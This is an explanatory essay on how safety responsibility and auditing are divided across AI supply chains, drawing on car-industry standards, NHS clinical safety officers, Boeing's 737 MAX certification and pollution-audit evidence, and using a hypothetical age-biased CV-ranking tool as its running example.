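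The standard grades how much risk reduction a part needs, from level A to level D, the strictest. It also has a chapter on development that several companies share. Frese, Hatebur and colleagues (2018), in *Integration of Development Interface Agreement, Supplier Safety Assessment and Safety Management*, describe how this works at Ford, where Frese was employed:

1. Each company has a safety manager, who writes a safety plan that names a responsible person for every activity.
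2. The carmaker and the supplier sign a development interface agreement. For each safety document, it states who writes it, when it is due, how much of it the other side sees and how closely the other side reviews it.
3. A team from the carmaker examines the supplier's documents, processes and safety measures. It then recommends accepting the part, accepting it on conditions or rejecting it.

A carmaker's agreement with a supplier can let the carmaker read a document at the supplier's site without receiving a copy. Model developers who cite trade secrets could also let customers read documents under supervision.

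Frese and colleagues found that the paperwork can be hard to manage because documents were spread across companies and one company's deadline often depended on another's unfinished work. A supplier cannot write detailed safety requirements until the carmaker has set the safety goals behind them. They added a master list of documents, a map of their dependencies, and a progress tracker. They also advise assessors to read engineering documents, since process descriptions and presentations reveal less about how a supplier works. They report that Ford's pilot projects went well but give no figures on defects or accidents. The standard also has no fixed method for splitting technical responsibilities, so a well-documented agreement can still divide the work badly.

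The nearest counterpart in AI law is the written supplier agreement under Article 25 of the EU's AI Act, but a carmaker would expect far more detail. In the hiring case, the software firm and the retailer already deal with each other and could write a detailed agreement in an afternoon. The firm could agree to test each new version on pairs of CVs that differ only in age and send the retailer the full results two weeks before release. The retailer would compare shortlisting rates by age every month and send the firm the counts. The agreement would also name one person at each company who can suspend the tool.

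The model developer is harder to include. A carmaker chooses a few suppliers for a vehicle and can reject one that fails its assessment. The software firm has no team to assess the model developer and buys too little to have much influence over it.

### Parts built for an unknown vehicle

Car suppliers also make parts without knowing which vehicle will use them. ISO 26262 calls such a part a safety element out of context. The supplier writes down its assumptions about the vehicle and designs the part to fit them. ZVEI's *Best Practice Guideline* explains that a safety manual lists the limits on use and the steps the buyer must take. The buyer then checks whether the assumptions hold in the real vehicle.

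*Certify the Uncertified* (2022) applies the idea to Jailhouse, a program that lets several pieces of software share a computer without interfering with each other. Jailhouse was not developed for cars, but a carmaker could still use it if its development met the standard and its assumptions held. The carmaker would have to analyse the consequences of any assumption that did not hold. The paper concludes that Jailhouse is far from completing that process.

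In the hiring case, the ranking tool causes problems without malfunctioning, because it does what its makers built it to do. Similarly, a car's camera may fail to recognise a pedestrian in low sun even when it has no fault. A second standard, ISO 21448, covers such limitations. Under it, a supplier that doesn't know which vehicle will use its part documents the part's known weaknesses, the conditions that trigger them and how often they may occur, according to *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024). The carmaker then confirms that the supplier's assumptions hold for the whole vehicle.

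Model cards and usage terms overlap with safety manuals, but they tend to contain warnings and prohibitions, while a safety manual would give the buyer something to check. The right-hand column below shows invented examples of what a developer could write for a firm that ranks CVs.

| Subject | A typical general warning | An assumption the software firm could check |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Outputs may reflect social biases. | In 10,000 pairs of English CVs that differed only in birth year, average scores differed by less than one point. Repeat this on your own CVs after fine-tuning. |
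| Human review | Do not rely on the model alone for hiring. | We assumed that a person reads every application. Reassess the product if its users read only the top of the list. |
| Updates | The model may change. | These results apply to this version only. Run the tests again before you switch. |

The developer of a general-purpose model can therefore supply assumptions like these for uses it has tested, but not a full set for every use. *A Semi-Formal Verification Methodology for Efficient Configuration Coverage* (2024), which concerns configurable chips, explains that a supplier must verify an out-of-context part in every possible configuration or argue why a gap is acceptable. A chip with ten settings of four options each has 4¹⁰ configurations, or about a million. A model that reads 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has (10⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰ possible inputs. Its developer can test only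 a tiny sample of these, and small changes in wording can change the answer. For a use outside the sample, the developer should write "untested" in the manual, so that the software firm knows the testing is left to it.

Written assumptions would also help in CERRE's hospital example, where one vendor's more accurate risk scores made another vendor's ward monitor less sensitive. The monitor's manual could have stated what share of older patients its maker expected to have high scores. When that share fell after the update, hospital staff would have known that an assumption had failed. But someone has to check the actual conditions against the written assumptions. In the car industry the carmaker does this, with a safety department and years of practice. Even so, *Safety Element out of Context* (2012) reported problems in applying the method across carmakers, their direct suppliers and chip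 makers. Many AI supply chains end with a hospital or a shop that has no safety department.

### A named clinician on each side

The English health service has two linked standards for digital products. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation that uses the product. Each requires a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered health or care professional, such as a doctor, a nurse or a social worker. The officer reviews the risks and signs off the product as safe to use.

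The manufacturer's officer first oversees a search for ways the product could harm patients. The result is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe for a particular use. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* traces the method to the nuclear industry. The manufacturer must give the buyer its safety case report and, according to the NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971*, state which precautions it is leaving to the buyer. The buyer's own officer then assesses the product in the setting where staff will use it. A manufacturer can reuse one report for all its customers, but every hospital has to write its own.

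This division suits AI quite well. It accounts for the different dangers that the maker and the user see, and it puts a person at each end who can talk to the other. The transferred precautions are close to the car industry's checkable assumptions, with a clinician to receive them.

However, compliance is poor. For *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (2025), Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations. The 178 that gave figures reported 14,747 uses of digital products, counting a product once for each organisation that used it. Among organisations that also supplied safety records, only 17.3% of uses had both reports and 70.1% had neither. Thirteen organisations had both reports for every product they used, and 16 had neither report for any product.

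A missing report does not prove that a product is dangerous or that nobody thought about its risks. Organisations probably also counted differently, since three hospital trusts reported three products each and another reported 1,115. But a hospital that cannot find a safety report cannot use it when the vendor sends an update. Mistakes in such software can spread widely. An error in QRISK2, a calculator of heart disease risk, forced clinicians to review patients who had been wrongly scored over seven years.

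A follow-up study helps explain the gap. According to BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation*, hospital trusts had the equivalent of 1.3 full-time safety officers on average. The earlier survey found about 107 products per trust, so each full-time officer would cover about 82, with less than three of the year's 220 working days for each. This overstates the time available, because most officers do the job alongside other duties, and in 11 organisations it belonged to a senior leader, such as the chief nurse. No central body monitors compliance, and in Hughes's terms the officers have a licence but hardly any mandate.

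NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that health organisations must "have regard to" the current versions, which date from 2018, so the standards are less legally binding than the word "mandatory" suggests. Changes to the law in July 2025 and February 2026 allow future versions to be binding, including on IT suppliers. NHS England held a public consultation on revising both standards, which closed on 11 September 2026. Its focus groups had already found that the standards do not adequately cover AI or the interactions between complex systems, and that the means of enforcing them are too weak.

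In its consultation, NHS England asked whether to keep the safety officer at all, and whether experienced people without a professional registration could do the job. It also asked whether the standards should cover risks that pass from one system to another, as in CERRE's hospital. Safehand, a consultancy in the field, points out in its *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 1* (2025) that the standard does not say in which country an officer must be registered. It doubts that someone who has never worked in the NHS can judge a British hospital's risks.

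Rather than create a new profession, the health service gave software safety training to people who already held a professional licence and could lose it. In Britain, occupational psychologists might play the same role in hiring, because only people on a public register may use that title. The software firm and the retailer could each appoint one to sign off the ranking tool. A large retailer could afford this, but a shop with six employees would need to share one through a trade association. Many other uses of AI, such as a general office assistant, have no obvious profession to draw on.

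### Should AI developers need a licence?

Another approach is to license the people who build AI. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, compared AI development with medicine, from which many companies had in effect borrowed their ethical principles, and found four differences. Doctors share the aim of helping patients and have a duty to put them first, but AI developers serve an employer whose interests may conflict with those of the people affected. Medicine has centuries of debate about what a good doctor does. It also has boards, committees and case histories that turn principles into daily practice. Finally, the medical profession can take away a doctor's livelihood, while a computing association can only expel a member, who can keep working.

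Mittelstadt also cites evidence that a written code does little by itself. One study found that the code of the Association for Computing Machinery barely affected software engineers' decisions. A review of research on professional codes found an effect on unethical behaviour only where organisations enforced the code and made it part of their culture.

He thought strong professional accountability was unlikely in the near term because earlier proposals to license computing professionals had made little progress. He still recommended licensing, starting with developers of high-risk or public-sector systems, such as face recognition for the police. He found it odd that the law licenses people who provide public services but not those who build systems to replace their judgement. He added that professional codes direct attention to unethical individuals and away from the companies that employ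 them.

Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai (2021) reply in *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* that these obstacles are conditions to change. In their main example, the developers of a hiring tool realise that it discriminates against minorities and that fixing it would make it perform worse. They tell their managers, who may ignore them or threaten to replace them. Everyone would be better off if all developers refused such work, but each one who refuses risks their job. Ethics specialists employed by the company face the same threat.

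Strümke and colleagues therefore want a mandatory licence for everyone who develops medium- or high-risk AI. National bodies would keep registers and maintain a common code, and a developer who broke it could lose the licence. They argue that an employer would then be unlikely to find a replacement for someone who refused to break the code, because all the candidates would follow it too.

That depends on nearly everyone refusing. Suppose an employer can ask 20 licensed developers, and each would refuse independently with probability r. The chance that at least one accepts is 1 − r²⁰:

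| Chance that each developer refuses | Chance that the employer finds someone |
|---|---|
| 90% | 88% |
| 99% | 18% |
| 99.9% | 2% |

A code could bring refusals close to 100% only if it were clear and developers expected to be caught breaking it. A ban on inventing test results might meet both conditions, but a duty to be fair would not, because honest developers disagree about how large a gap between age groups is acceptable. Mittelstadt warns that agreement on words like "fairness" hides such disputes. An employer could also move the work to a country that doesn't require licences.

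It is also unclear who would need a licence. Strümke and colleagues accept that AI projects draw on many occupations, some with their own professional bodies, and leave open who would count. A licence for people who train models would not cover the retailer's manager who sets the cut-off, while extending it to everyone who fine-tunes a model would bring in a great many small firms and hobbyists.

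A narrower version seems more workable. The law could require one licensed person to sign the safety case for a listed high-risk use, and protect that person from dismissal for refusing. This keeps the best part of Strümke and colleagues' argument, which is that professionals need support from outside the company before they can say no. The NHS figures suggest the signature would mean little unless the signatory had time to do the work and someone checked that it was done.

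### How Boeing helped to approve its own aircraft

An outside examiner seems the natural choice to check that a product is safe. Before an airline in the United States can fly a new type of aircraft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify the design. The manufacturer agrees with the FAA on how to show that the design meets each safety rule, then submits analyses and tests. If these are satisfactory, the FAA issues a certificate. It can still ground the aircraft later.

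The FAA has never had enough engineers to examine everything itself, so it delegates much of the work to employees of the manufacturer. These employees stay on the company's payroll but act for the FAA when they approve a document. By November 2016 the agency had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for Boeing's 737 MAX, according to the Department of Transportation's inspector general.

The MAX had new software called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down if an external sensor indicated that the nose was pointing too high. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the tail's control surface by up to 2.5 degrees, compared with 0.6 in the earlier design. Some FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the staff who decided how much training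 pilots needed told the inspector general that they did not.

Boeing also assumed that pilots would react to a mistaken MCAS activation within about four seconds. In 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic. A committee of the US House of Representatives found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this result. The pilots' manual did not describe MCAS. After faulty sensor readings, MCAS repeatedly forced down the noses of a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

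Everyone in this system had a defined role, but the division of work helped to hide the hazard, because the FAA's engineers had reviewed a milder version of MCAS and could assume that Boeing's delegates were watching the rest. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the House committee obtained, 39% of the delegates who answered had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The safety of MCAS also depended on an assumption about how pilots would respond, but pilots were never told what they were expected to do.

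Delegation is sometimes reasonable. The FAA has used it for decades, during which flying became far safer, and a manufacturer's engineers often know a design better than any official. In December 2020 Congress kept delegation but tightened the rules. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS, the FAA approves individual delegates, and supervisors may not interfere with the delegates' work.

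AI developers control even more of the process than Boeing did, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. If an outside examiner tested an early version of a model and the developer later changed it, the examiner would be in the same position as the FAA's engineers. A model's certificate should therefore lapse when the developer makes a significant change, unless the examiner has seen the change and agreed that it does not matter.

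### Who examines AI systems now

Independent examination of AI exists, but few laws require it. Organisations such as METR and the UK government's AI Security Institute test advanced models, usually by agreement with the developer. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models asks companies to use outside evaluators for the riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available. An early version of California's SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed. The AI Act lets providers of hiring tools carry out their own assessments.

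New York City's Local Law 144 allows an employer to screen job candidates with an automated tool only if an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the audit. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects each group and divides that by the rate for the group it selects most. In 2024, Lucas Wright and colleagues looked for these summaries from 391 employers and found 18. The other employers may still have been complying with the law, because an employer can decide that its tool has too little influence on hiring decisions to be covered.

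The law covers sex, race and ethnicity, but not age, so an honest auditor could complete an audit of the retailer's ranking tool without finding that older applicants had 61% of the chance younger ones had.

Some proposals would create a market of licensed examiners. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield suggested in 2019 that governments set the outcomes they want and license private bodies to achieve them. AI companies would have to choose one of these bodies and follow its rules. The bodies could hire specialists and update their methods faster than a government department. But a company might choose the most lenient one, so the government would need to check results and withdraw licences, which requires some of the expertise it was relying on the private bodies to provide.

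A 2025 California bill, SB 813, proposed a softer version. Developers who volunteered for certification by a state-approved private body would have gained a defence against some injury lawsuits. The bill did not pass that year. If the certification checks were weak, an injured person could lose a claim because of a certificate that meant little. It would be safer to treat the certificate as evidence of reasonable care that a claimant can rebut.

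The UK government plans to start with the people who audit AI. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, from September 2025, proposes a group of professional and standards bodies to write a voluntary code of ethics, describe the skills AI auditors need and set out what information they should receive. Professional certification or registration could follow. The government preferred this to certifying audit methods or accrediting audit firms because the standards for judging them were not ready. It also announced £11 million for new assurance techniques. Starting with auditors is sensible, but registering them would not require any company to hire one.

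### What an auditor would need

An auditor of the retailer's tool could not get everything from one company:

| What the auditor wants to know | Access needed | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the tool score older applicants lower? | Permission to submit many pairs of CVs | Software firm |
| Did fine-tuning cause the gap? | The original model and the hiring records | Model developer and software firm |
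| Did the labelling instructions contribute? | Instructions, scores and workers' comments | Model developer and contractor |
| Who lost an interview? | Applicants' ages and shortlisting results | Retailer |

Interface agreements like the car industry's could help, because each contract could require the supplier to admit an auditor. Without such terms, the auditor will examine only what the client controls and may mistake it for the whole system. A supplier can reasonably ask for confidentiality and supervised access, but it should not be able to veto publication of a serious finding.

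How auditors are paid also matters, and there is good experimental evidence for this from pollution audits. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit. In an experiment described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues changed the system for a randomly chosen group of factories. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had a second team recheck some readings. Later they also paid auditors for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

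The experiment made several changes at once, so it cannot show how much of the effect was due to payment alone. A regulator could copy the package for AI by collecting fees from developers and assigning the auditors. New York's law forbids auditors to have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor, but one of those companies normally still chooses and pays them. Few people can audit the most advanced models, and many of them used to work for the developers or hope to. Random assignment would therefore do less to make these auditors independent than it did in Gujarat.

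The recheck is harder to copy because it needs an agreed measurement. Two teams that sample the same chimney should get similar numbers, but two teams that test a model for deception may use different scenarios and reach different conclusions, even if both are careful. Certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, avoids this problem because auditors examine a company's procedures, but a company can follow good procedures and still sell a biased tool. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) suggests having auditors examine a safety case. The company would have to argue openly that it had considered all the relevant conditions of use, and the auditor would look for any it had missed.

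Agreed measurements of age bias in hiring are feasible. A regulator could specify the paired-CV test, the comparison of shortlisting rates and the size of gap that requires an explanation, and a second auditor could repeat both checks. Auditors of advanced models have no equivalent measurements for loss of control, so for now their reports will depend more on judgement. Readers will therefore need to know who chose the tests and what the developer refused to show the auditors.
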